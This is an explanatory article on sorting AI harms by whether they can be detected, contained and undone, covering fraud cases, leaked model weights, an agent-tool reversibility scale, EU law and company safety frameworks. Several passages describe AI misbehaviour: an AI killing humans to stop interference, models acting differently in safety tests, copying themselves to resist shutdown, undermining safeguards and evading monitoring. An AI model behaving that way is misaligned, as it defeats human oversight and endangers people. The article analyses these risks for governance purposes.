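# Sorting AI harms by whether they can be detected, contained and undone

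## What does it mean for a harm to be reversible or recoverable?

Researchers sort the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or helps people to cause by whether they are reversible and whether they are recoverable. A harm is reversible if someone can restore the victim or system to its earlier state. It is recoverable if society regains its functions and its ability to act, even if some losses are permanent. These harms range from fraud, false content and computer break-ins, through engineered pandemics and the theft or release of AI models, to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Engineers have made many technologies safer by letting failures occur, learning from them and correcting the system, a strategy called fix-after-failure. This strategy requires someone who is still able to make the corrections, and AI harms differ greatly in whether they leave such a person.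 Some laws and official risk schemes already use reversibility to grade harms.

Money lost to an AI-enabled fraud can sometimes be recovered if the victim reports it quickly. In March 2025 a finance director at a multinational company joined a Zoom call in which fraudsters used deepfakes, AI-generated likenesses of real people, to impersonate his chief executive. The next day he paid more than US$499,000 into an account they controlled in Singapore, and they moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. He noticed the fraud a day after paying, when they asked for another US$1.4 million. He told his bank, which alerted the police, and a day later police in the two cities had frozen the whole sum, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

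In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers. They could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Within days, the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a network in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. In a letter to Meta that June, the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) warned that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". The leak was easy to detect because the copy was public, but no intermediary could undo it in the way a bank can sometimes reverse a payment.

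To correct a harm, someone has to detect it, contain it and undo the damage. In the deepfake case, the detection delay (the time from the start of the harm until someone able to act knew of it) was about a day. The response time (from detection until the harm stopped growing) was about another day. Freezing the accounts contained the loss, and undoing it means returning the money to the company.

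A few more days of delay can greatly reduce how much money is recovered. Mothership (2026), a Singapore news site, reported an impersonation fraud in which a company sent US$36.3 million between 13 and 17 April 2026, before its chief executive checked with the real chairman. Police seized US$9.7 million in Singapore and a little over US$11.1 million in Hong Kong, but not the remaining sum of roughly US$15 million.

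When a harm cannot be undone, detecting and containing it can still keep it from spreading, but cannot repair the damage already done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) states formally that reviewing an AI system's actions and being able to reverse them cannot substitute for preventing irreversible harm. This is close to true by definition, but it is easy to forget when a system has a good audit log and an undo button.

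### Reversible for whom, recoverable for whom

The frozen payment is both reversible and recoverable. A death is irreversible, but societies recover from most disasters, including some that kill enormous numbers of people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites two catastrophes that allowed eventual recovery: the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Human extinction is neither reversible nor recoverable.

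The remaining combination is a reversible harm from which society does not recover. This is possible because the harm can be reversible for one victim while another cannot recover from it. For example, a ministry or company that hands some of its decisions to AI systems can take back any one of them, so each transfer is reversible for that institution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a hypothetical path on which such transfers erode human influence until humanity as a whole has no realistic means of restoring it.

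Whether a harm is reversible depends on who or what is harmed. If criminals lock a hospital's computers and a patient dies because they can't be treated, the harm is irreversible for the patient. The hospital may rebuild its systems from backups within weeks, and the country's health service may barely be affected. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, distinguish seven classes of victim, including individuals, communities, institutions, ecosystems and abstract goods such as democratic norms, and the answer can be different for each class.

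"Recoverable" is also a much looser word than "reversible". Sienicki and Sienicki note that a civilisation can recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, as long as it has enough capacity for a viable future. A recoverable loss need not be a tolerable one. Grey and Segerie set the threshold for catastrophe at about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, and still consider such events generally recoverable.

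### What exact restoration requires

Software is a convenient place to pin down what "undo" involves, because an experimenter can compare the state before and after. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by calling on tools such as a file editor, a database or a mail service. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

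1. A full record of the prior state exists, and the actor has access to it.
2. The actor can already write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to a private text file can pass all three tests when the agent saves a copy first, the agent has permission to write to the file, and nobody else has opened it. But if a colleague later adds a paragraph, restoring the old copy deletes that paragraph. In eight trials by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the whole file destroyed the later edit every time. A more selective merge removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both edits had touched the same line.

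A payment is well recorded, since the bank's ledger shows the amount, the date and both accounts, but the payer cannot reverse it alone. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall and for a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover losses that the reversal might cause, while an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. An outsider has also received the money, so a payment fails two of the three conditions. Victims still have a fair chance of getting their money back. In 2025, banks froze US$507 million, or 61 per cent, of the US$833 million lost in 3,574 domestic cases that the team handled. Part of the reason is that money is interchangeable, so victims need only the same sum back, even if a thief has held it.

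A leaked secret can't be fully recovered, because the people who have learned it can't be made to forget it. The owner of a leaked document still has the original, and may even be able to delete the page where it appeared, but neither makes the document secret again. Similarly, when LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta still had its copy but could no longer decide who ran the model. Some leaked secrets can be made useless, as when a company changes a leaked password, but leaked weights keep working for whoever has them.

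Outsiders can also make a change permanent by acting on it. *Metis AI* (2026) uses the term "consequential irreversibility" for digital actions whose legal, financial, reputational or institutional effects spread through human systems and cannot be undone. Its example is a judge publishing a sentence. Even if an appeal court later overturns the sentence, the person has still lost the months already served.

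### Restoration, compensation and adaptation

When an insurer refunds a fraud victim and the thief keeps the money, the victim's balance returns to its previous amount, but the insurer now bears the loss. This is compensation, which means making up for a loss, for instance with money, without restoring what was lost. Courts likewise award money for deaths, though the payment can't bring the person back.

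Researchers do not always distinguish reversing a harm from compensating for it. Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories of harm by reversibility, with environmental harm as the least reversible and financial or occupational harm as the most. They base the last placement on restitution, re-employment, insurance and welfare, but insurance and welfare are plainly compensation. They also rank infrastructure damage as less reversible than physical or medical harm, even though engineers can rebuild a bridge and physical or medical harm includes death. This seems to be because a collapsing bridge may also kill people. If so, whole categories are too broad to rank by reversibility, and researchers have to assess particular losses instead.

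Adaptation lowers the chance or severity of the next loss without undoing the past one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from recovery in its account of societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. After a cyberattack, rebuilding computers from offline backups is recovery, while reporting the incident to a body that can warn others is adaptation. When restoration is impossible, adaptation may be the main response left. For example, the senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA asked what lessons the company had learned and whether it had changed its policies on sharing models, but did not ask for the file back.

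### How hard the labels are to assign

Waghmare and Sufi created a five-class scale, R0 to R4, that distinguishes restoration from compensation. They then compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside software, and gave each tool a draft label. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the labels.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools in registry | Tools in review | Labels confirmed |
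|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | The three conditions above | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to a state the user accepts as equivalent | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and the like | 115 | 34 | 30 |

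By these draft labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change anything can do something irreversible. The scale's suggested policy is that an agent may take R0 and R1 actions by itself, but should never take an R4 action without a person's authorisation.

Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and left two open for lack of evidence. Of the ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher on the scale and six were lower. The disagreement was worst for the tools the registry called restorable, where an optimistic label would do the most damage. The review confirmed that label for only one of the 31 tools and moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

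Seventy-five out of 148 is not an error rate, and Waghmare and Sufi do not present it as one. The only reviewer, a co-author of the study, made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches, and some of those proposals contained mistakes. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting the results by the registry's real mix gives a match of about 74 per cent. Many of the differences come from reasonable questions that the scale does not fully settle, such as whether an incidental notification counts as an outsider seeing the change, or who would have to carry out the repair.

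Still, almost every revision went towards harder recovery, and some of the experiments support this direction. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a documented way to undo a saved change. In the trials it worked for ordinary changes, but during a merge of two versions it lost the record of that merge, so the label "restorable" was true only in some circumstances. When the experimenters closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Anyone can test single commands like these in an afternoon. Calling a cyber intrusion or a disinformation campaign "reversible" covers thousands of actions and many victims, so that label probably deserves even less confidence.

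### Harms that allow no second attempt

After most irreversible harms, people can still do better next time. Nobody can take back the leaked LLaMA weights, but a developer can guard its next model more closely. A single-shot harm removes that chance because its first full occurrence exceeds what society can recover from, or destroys the means of applying the lesson. Partial or smaller versions may come first, and people can learn from those.

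The more familiar form is a loss too great to recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki place human extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse at this extreme. In such a collapse, people may survive, but the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation is permanently lost.

People can lose the means of applying the lesson without any such destruction. In what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it, though people may stay alive and prosperous. Grey and Segerie write that existential risks make learning from failure impossible by definition. That is right for extinction but less exact for disempowerment, since disempowered people might understand what had gone wrong and still lack the authority or the tools to do anything about it.

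Calling a harm single-shot is a strong claim, because nobody can observe at the time that it is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose analysis is conceptual and offers no probabilities, accept that an argument that humanity will go extinct must show why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail, and that evidence of severe disruption is not enough. People live in many places under very different conditions, and Europe recovered after the Black Death killed a third of its population. These facts count against easy predictions of extinction or final collapse. Europe's recovery is much less relevant to disempowerment, because the survivors of the Black Death still decided what to do next.

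## How do existing laws and risk schemes use reversibility?

Government science advisers were grading risks by reversibility well before anyone wrote rules for AI. In 1998 the German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed judging environmental risks by reversibility and several other criteria, in addition to probability and potential damage. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn built on the council's work in a report, *Prometheus unbound* (1999), and an article, *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). Lawmakers and AI companies have since written their own tests of reversibility, which differ in whose losses count and in what anyone has to do once a harm is classified.

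### Criteria from environmental risk

The 1999 report lists eight criteria. Damage potential and probability are the familiar ones. Incertitude covers the doubts that a probability estimate leaves out, ubiquity is the geographic spread of the damage, and potential of mobilisation is the social conflict that a risk may provoke. The other three concern time:

- Persistency is how long the damage lasts.
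- Irreversibility means that nobody can restore the situation to its state before the damage.
- Delay effect is the time between the initial event and the damage it causes.

Persistence, delay and reversibility can vary separately. A chemical may stay in the soil for decades until someone digs it out, so the damage is persistent but reversible. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker inhales it, so the harm is delayed, and a death from that cancer is irreversible. Klinke and Renn also use a looser idea of restoration than Waghmare and Sufi, who test for exact restoration in software. Klinke and Renn's examples are reforestation and cleaning polluted water, and a replanted forest does not contain the same trees.

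Eight criteria allow a huge number of combinations, but most are rare or purely theoretical, so Klinke and Renn kept six classes, each for risks that are extreme in some respect. They named the classes after figures from Greek myth and legend.

| Class | What marks it | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Enormous damage, very low probability | Nuclear power plants, large dams | Reduce the possible damage, strengthen resilience |
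| Cyclops | Large damage, unknown probability | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions | Find out the probability, prepare for surprises |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Some uses of genetic engineering | Take precautions, do more research |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, persistent and irreversible effects | Long-lived organic pollutants | Find substitutes, limit use and spread |
| Cassandra | High probability and large damage, after a long delay | Climate change | Build awareness and long-term responsibility |
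| Medusa | Little damage by experts' estimates, but strong public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust, communicate the evidence |

In their 2002 article, Klinke and Renn group these responses into three strategies. They recommend ordinary risk management for Damocles and Cyclops risks, since experts know roughly how bad the damage could be. For Pythia and Pandora risks, the evidence is too weak to judge this, so they recommend precaution, which means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. They recommend public discussion for Cassandra risks, which are distant dangers that people ignore, and for Medusa risks, which are small dangers that people fear.

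Irreversibility leads to precaution here because it combines with spread and uncertainty. If regulators wait for proof that a pollutant is harmful, it may already be everywhere, and they can't collect it again. Leaked model weights are similar because copies spread widely and last, nobody can recall them all, and it is hard to predict what people will do with them. On these criteria they would belong in Pandora's box. An engineered pandemic is harder to place, since it could combine the enormous damage of a Cyclops risk with the spread and irreversibility of a Pandora risk. Classes based on one extreme quality work less well for risks that are extreme in several ways, which are often the most important risks.

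### Three chances to prevent extinction

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide a path to extinction into three phases and ask how people could stop it in each. They focus on recovery by humanity as a whole.

- **Origin** is how the damage starts, and the defence is prevention. A risk may be natural, or come from an accident, from malice, from a harm that nobody foresaw, or from large groups that fail to cooperate or fight each other.
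- **Scaling** is how a catastrophe becomes global, and the defence is response. Some events, such as a large asteroid strike, are global from the start. Others grow by leverage, in a few large steps, or cascade through many smaller ones.
- **Endgame** is how a global catastrophe reaches everyone, and the defence is resilience. It might be everywhere at once, travel with people, or involve someone hunting down the survivors. It might also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment or permanently removing an ability that people need to survive.

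A terrorist release of an engineered virus is malicious in origin, cascades from person to person, and reaches everyone by travelling with them. In another example, an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. This threat is unforeseen in origin, scales by leverage, and ends with the system deliberately seeking people out. Isolated communities and shelters offer some protection against the virus, but less against an AI system that can anticipate the survivors' plans.

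The probability of extinction from a given risk is the product of three numbers:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. They multiply because extinction requires a global catastrophe, which requires a catastrophe. Since g and e are each conditional on the previous step having happened, the formula holds even if the three defences do not fail independently.

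Suppose c is 20 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 5 per cent. Then p is 0.1 per cent, and halving any one of the three halves p. But taking four percentage points off c lowers p only to 0.08 per cent, while taking four points off e lowers it to 0.02 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given budget could halve each factor. A factor close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. For instance, people can do little to stop the damage becoming global after a large asteroid has struck, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. When every defence has a fair chance of working and the budget is large, it makes sense to fund all three, because the cheap improvements to any one of them run out.

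This scheme does not score irreversibility separately. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild, the scheme counts that as a success for the last defence. The article leaves out permanent losses other than extinction, so it would cover the disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe only if that eventually led to extinction. It also does not model how the defences affect one another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

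The scheme is more helpful on detection and response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say a cascading risk is more likely to get past the response if it hinders cooperation, looks harmless at first, or develops very quickly or very slowly. Very fast risks leave no time to act, and people tend to put off acting on very slow ones. A response plan also has to survive the event it is meant for. Their example of one that wouldn't is a contingency plan for power cuts that exists only on computers.

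### European law and the individual victim

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) focuses much more on individuals. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and policing. Under Article 7, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add a use in one of the listed areas if its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of uses already listed. Companies that provide a listed system must manage its risks, build in automatic logs, and design it so that people can override its output or stop it.

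The Commission must consider eleven criteria when it compares these risks. One of them, Article 7(2)(i), is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Under the same provision, an outcome that has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily corrigible or reversible.

A welfare office that uses an AI system might wrongly stop someone's payments, then restore them a week later and send the missing money. The office's records would then be correct and its budget barely affected, but the person may have gone a week without food or missed the rent. If the decision had an adverse impact on a fundamental right, the Commission may not treat it as easily reversible, even if the correction was simple for the office.

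Article 7 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so under this exclusion a company will rarely be able to argue that its system belongs off the list because mistakes are easy to undo. Pointing to compensation will not help much either, because the Commission must leave out claims for damages when it considers, under another criterion, whether EU law already offers effective redress. Still, the Act sets no weights for the eleven criteria, and an outcome that is hard to reverse does not by itself put a use on the list.

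In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changes Articles 6 and 10 but not Article 7. It also postpones the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Article 7* in the online edition of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that article now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

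The amendments also ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The preamble lists the "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims as one reason. Deleting such an image from a platform does not undo the harm to the person in it, even though society as a whole continues to function.

### European law and society as a whole

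The same Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The most capable of these may pose systemic risks, which can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means. Independent experts drafted the Code, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool.

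Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code's chapter on safety and security lists six contributing characteristics of a systemic risk:

1. It depends on capability, so it grows as models become more capable or appears only in highly capable ones.
2. It depends on reach, so it grows as more people and businesses use the model.
3. It has high velocity and may develop faster than people can respond.
4. It compounds or cascades, setting off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
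5. It is difficult or impossible to reverse, because the changes it causes last and would take extraordinary effort to remedy, if anyone can remedy them at all.
6. It has an asymmetric impact, so a few people or events can do disproportionate damage.

The wording on reversal covers both permanent losses and very expensive repairs, which roughly match R3 and R4, the top two classes of Waghmare and Sufi's scale. It applies only to risks that would cause lasting changes on a large scale, whereas the Act's test for high-risk uses treats every harm to someone's health or rights as hard to reverse.

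A "contributing" characteristic is only one of several considerations. Developers use the list when looking for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the Code must assess those four regardless of how reversible they think the harms would be.

The Code sets a deadline for the first report of an incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

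| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines make more sense as a ranking by how much a quick warning could still achieve than by how irreversible the harm is for the victim. Ranking by irreversibility would put death first. After a power network fails or someone steals a model's weights, officials may be able to protect other networks or warn likely targets. A report on a single death cannot help the person who died, though it may prevent another.

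The deadlines run from when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they do not limit how long detection takes. If a thief copies the weights and the developer notices six months later, a report within five days of the discovery is still on time. The Act counts disruption of infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, and engineers may not know within the two-day deadline whether they can restore a damaged network. A developer that waits to be sure before reporting could lose most of the time in which a warning would help.

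The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, examine models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate.

### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable"

AI companies also decide for themselves which dangers to prepare for before they release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of 15 April 2025, calls the most closely watched capabilities Tracked Categories. A capability belongs there if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

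1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that kind of attacker, using the tools that existed in 2021 without advanced AI.
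5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome has occurred, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The last criterion combines two tests, and a harm needs to pass only one of them.

| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
|---|---|---|
| **People feel the harm at once** | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
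| **The harm comes later** | Does not meet it | Meets the criterion |

A harm can meet OpenAI's criterion by being either immediate or irreversible, so the criterion includes harms that are entirely recoverable. Suppose a cyberattack stops payments and factories across a continent, and companies rebuild their systems from backups within a month. If the losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars on the first day, the attack meets the criterion even though nearly everything returns to normal. Including such attacks makes sense because a harm that arrives all at once leaves no time for containment. But it means that the harms in OpenAI's Tracked Categories are not necessarily irreversible.

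The "or" also covers harms that arrive slowly but that nobody can avert. If someone releases a pathogen that no vaccine, treatment or quarantine could stop, the deaths are inevitable from the day of the release, even if the first patients fall ill weeks later.

The criterion excludes only delayed harms that have a feasible remedy. Fix-after-failure ought to work for these harms, but only if people notice them in time and apply the remedy, and the criterion requires neither. Klinke and Renn's Cassandra class consists of dangers that people foresee but still fail to act on.

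OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research). It describes the risk from self-improvement as potentially irremediable, because capabilities could rise too quickly, and be too hard to track, for oversight to keep up. Each area has two thresholds. At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it deploys a model. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what they would be.

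A capability can miss the list for reasons that have nothing to do with recovery. OpenAI puts five others in Research Categories, which it studies without treating them as fully tracked:

- carrying out long tasks without human direction
- performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

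OpenAI expects nuclear harms to be much more severe than radiological ones, and few harms are less reversible than a nuclear explosion. But it leaves nuclear weapons out of its Tracked Categories because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings, and because building one requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI puts the risk of a model copying itself and resisting shutdown in its Research Categories because it considers the threat model too immature.

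OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. The company said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and that many of these problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, so the removal does not show that OpenAI considers political manipulation reversible.

OpenAI's framework also departs from the practice of fixing problems only after they occur. It says past deployments are an important source of evidence about existing risks, but new risks of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has experienced them.

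OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers more harms than its Preparedness Framework, which remains in use. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or US$1 billion of damage in a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The new framework covers the same four systemic risks as the Code of Practice, so it again includes harmful manipulation.

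OpenAI plans to handle manipulation differently from the other three. It calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing the model before release. This is reasonable for an influence campaign that can be detected through its many linked accounts, because testing a model in a laboratory would not reveal those accounts. But monitoring after release works only if OpenAI notices the campaign soon enough and the damage up to that point is tolerable. A campaign in the last two days before an election could fail both conditions. Developers also cannot monitor a model this way once its weights are public and people run it on their own computers.

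OpenAI bases its loss-of-control tiers more on detection than on repair. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade several detection methods. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI says these tiers may change substantially, except those for self-improvement.

OpenAI says its five criteria drew partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of early 2025, which also requires a catastrophic outcome to be instantaneous or irremediable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, instead set thresholds by what a model could do, chiefly helping to make weapons of mass destruction and automating AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took a similar approach in September 2025 but included a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

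### Where the schemes disagree

The schemes differ most in whose recovery they count. If a medical AI system kills one patient, European law does not allow the Commission to call the outcome easily reversible. The same death is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and the calculation by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doesn't include it. Each choice suits its purpose, because a regulator has to protect individual patients, while a plan to prevent extinction has to give pandemics more attention than individual medical errors.

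| Scheme | Whose loss it measures | What follows from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Klinke and Renn | People and the environment | Risk management, precaution or public discussion |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Humanity | A division of money between prevention, response and resilience |
| AI Act, Article 7 | The people a system affects | One argument for legal duties on a type of use |
| Code of Practice | Society and the EU market | One argument for assessing a risk as systemic |
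| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people, or the economy | With four other criteria, tests and safeguards before release |

The schemes also treat delayed harms differently. Klinke and Renn consider a risk worse if its effects are long delayed, because people don't act on a danger they can't yet feel. Under OpenAI's criterion, a delay can take a harm off the list, as long as a feasible remedy exists. Both are right about some cases. A delay helps when someone has detected the harm and can use the time to contain it, as with a known outbreak, but it makes things worse when the damage is growing unnoticed. A scheme that records the delay but not whether anyone can detect the harm during it will get one of these cases wrong.

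The Code requires developers to assess manipulation, while OpenAI dropped it from one framework and relies mainly on monitoring in the other. They differ here for another reason, which is that nobody has a good measure of how much a campaign changed people's beliefs or whether later corrections changed them back. Without one, a company can assume that the harm is recoverable and a regulator can assume the opposite, and neither has to produce much evidence.

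In most of these schemes, reversibility is one consideration among several, so a wrong label does limited damage. The "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" proposed in a preprint would give it a larger role by using irreversibility to route harms to different legal tracks. Courts and regulators could keep ordinary liability for harms that money or correction can mend, and reserve stricter rules for the rest. But a mistaken label would put a case under the wrong rules from the start. Sufi's review rejected nearly all the "restorable" labels for software tools, whose effects are far easier to trace than those of a cyberattack or a published model.

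Whoever assigns the label therefore has considerable power. Under Article 7, the Commission assigns it and must apply criteria set by law. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership can reject this advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, even though the potential harm is no more reversible than before. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

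## How can recoverability be put into numbers?

A simple model can roughly estimate how much damage a faster response would prevent and how much damage better repairs would undo, which a label such as "hard to reverse" does not show. The numbers below are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, except where a named source supplies them.

### Growth and delay

Some harms grow by doubling, as when each infected person or computer infects others. If a harm doubles every d days until someone contains it, the damage at containment is

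H = H₀ × 2^((D + R)/d)

Here H₀ is the damage at the start, D is the detection delay and R is the response time. Suppose the harm doubles every 3 days, and detection and response take 30 days together. The damage then doubles ten times and grows 1,024-fold. If people halve the total delay to 15 days, the damage doubles only five times and grows 32-fold, so the final damage is about 97 per cent lower. If the harm instead doubles every 30 days, it doubles once over the full delay, and halving the delay prevents less than a third of the damage.

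Other harms grow at a constant rate. A billing program that overcharges a hundred customers a day does half as much damage if it is stopped after 15 days instead of 30.

When a harm doubles quickly, halving its initial size (H₀) only makes up for a short delay in responding. In the first example, it halves the final damage, as would acting 3 days sooner.

The early COVID-19 epidemic in Europe had roughly these proportions. In *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020), Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues estimated that cases doubled about every three days before governments intervened, and that the effect of a control measure typically became visible only after nine days. On 13 March 2020 the UK advised people with symptoms to isolate. Over the next nine days, new confirmed cases per day rose about eightfold, which is three doublings. At that speed, doubling a region's hospital capacity would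 delay a shortage of beds by only three days. Pellis and colleagues argue that officials can judge how urgently to act from the doubling time and the delay, but not from the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects).

Most of the nine days was the time people took to develop symptoms and then become ill enough for hospital. Meanwhile, officials could not tell whether a measure was working, and governments across Europe kept introducing stricter ones. In cases like this, the response time includes the wait to find out whether the response has worked.

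The formula applies only early in an outbreak. Starting from one person, 33 doublings would exceed the world's population, so growth has to slow well before then as fewer people are left to infect. People also change their behaviour when they notice a danger, which lengthens d.

### What repair can and cannot reduce

If people can restore a share s of the damage H, the remaining loss is (1 − s) × H. In the table, each harm starts at 1 unit and s is 80 per cent.

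| How the harm grows | Damage after 30 days | Damage after 15 days | Loss left if people act after 30 days and restore 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 days | 1,024 | 32 | 205 |
| Grows by 1 unit a day | 31 | 16 | 6.2 |
| Doubles every 30 days | 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

For the fastest harm, halving the delay and repairing nothing leaves less damage than repairing 80 per cent after the full delay, but for the other two it leaves more. The table understates the damage from a slow response because it keeps s the same however late people act. In the impersonation frauds described earlier, police secured a smaller share of the money when the victim raised the alarm later.

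Some losses cannot be repaired. If deaths and leaked secrets make up 20 per cent of the damage, s cannot rise above 80 per cent, however much anyone spends on repair. The amount of irreparable damage shrinks only if H does, so people have to contain the harm sooner or prevent it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a formal version of this point, which they also call Theorem B. They model a company whose AI agent takes actions such as moving money. The company can review the agent's actions and block harmful ones, make actions reversible, or prevent some irreversible actions by making them impossible, for instance by withholding a permission. The proof rests on four assumptions:

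1. Each type of harm is a sum of separate losses, which the controls scale down.
2. Enough review or reversibility can shrink the recoverable losses towards zero.
3. Only prevention reduces the irreversible losses, and each irreversible event costs at least a fixed amount, θ.
4. The company judges its risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss across its worst outcomes, and uses the most damaging of a finite list of attack scenarios.

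If the company does no prevention, its expected shortfall then cannot fall below

θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

where p is the probability of an irreversible event in one episode of the agent's work, and 1 − τ is the share of episodes that count as the worst. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, θ is US$50,000, p is just under 0.6 per cent, and the company looks at the worst 1 per cent of episodes. Irreversible events therefore make up nearly 60 per cent of those worst episodes, and the average loss across them is at least nearly US$30,000. The company is willing to accept US$2,500. No amount of review or reversibility can close that gap. The cheapest acceptable design makes about 99 per cent of the irreversible class impossible, although a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review. These figures are also illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee did not estimate them from any real system.

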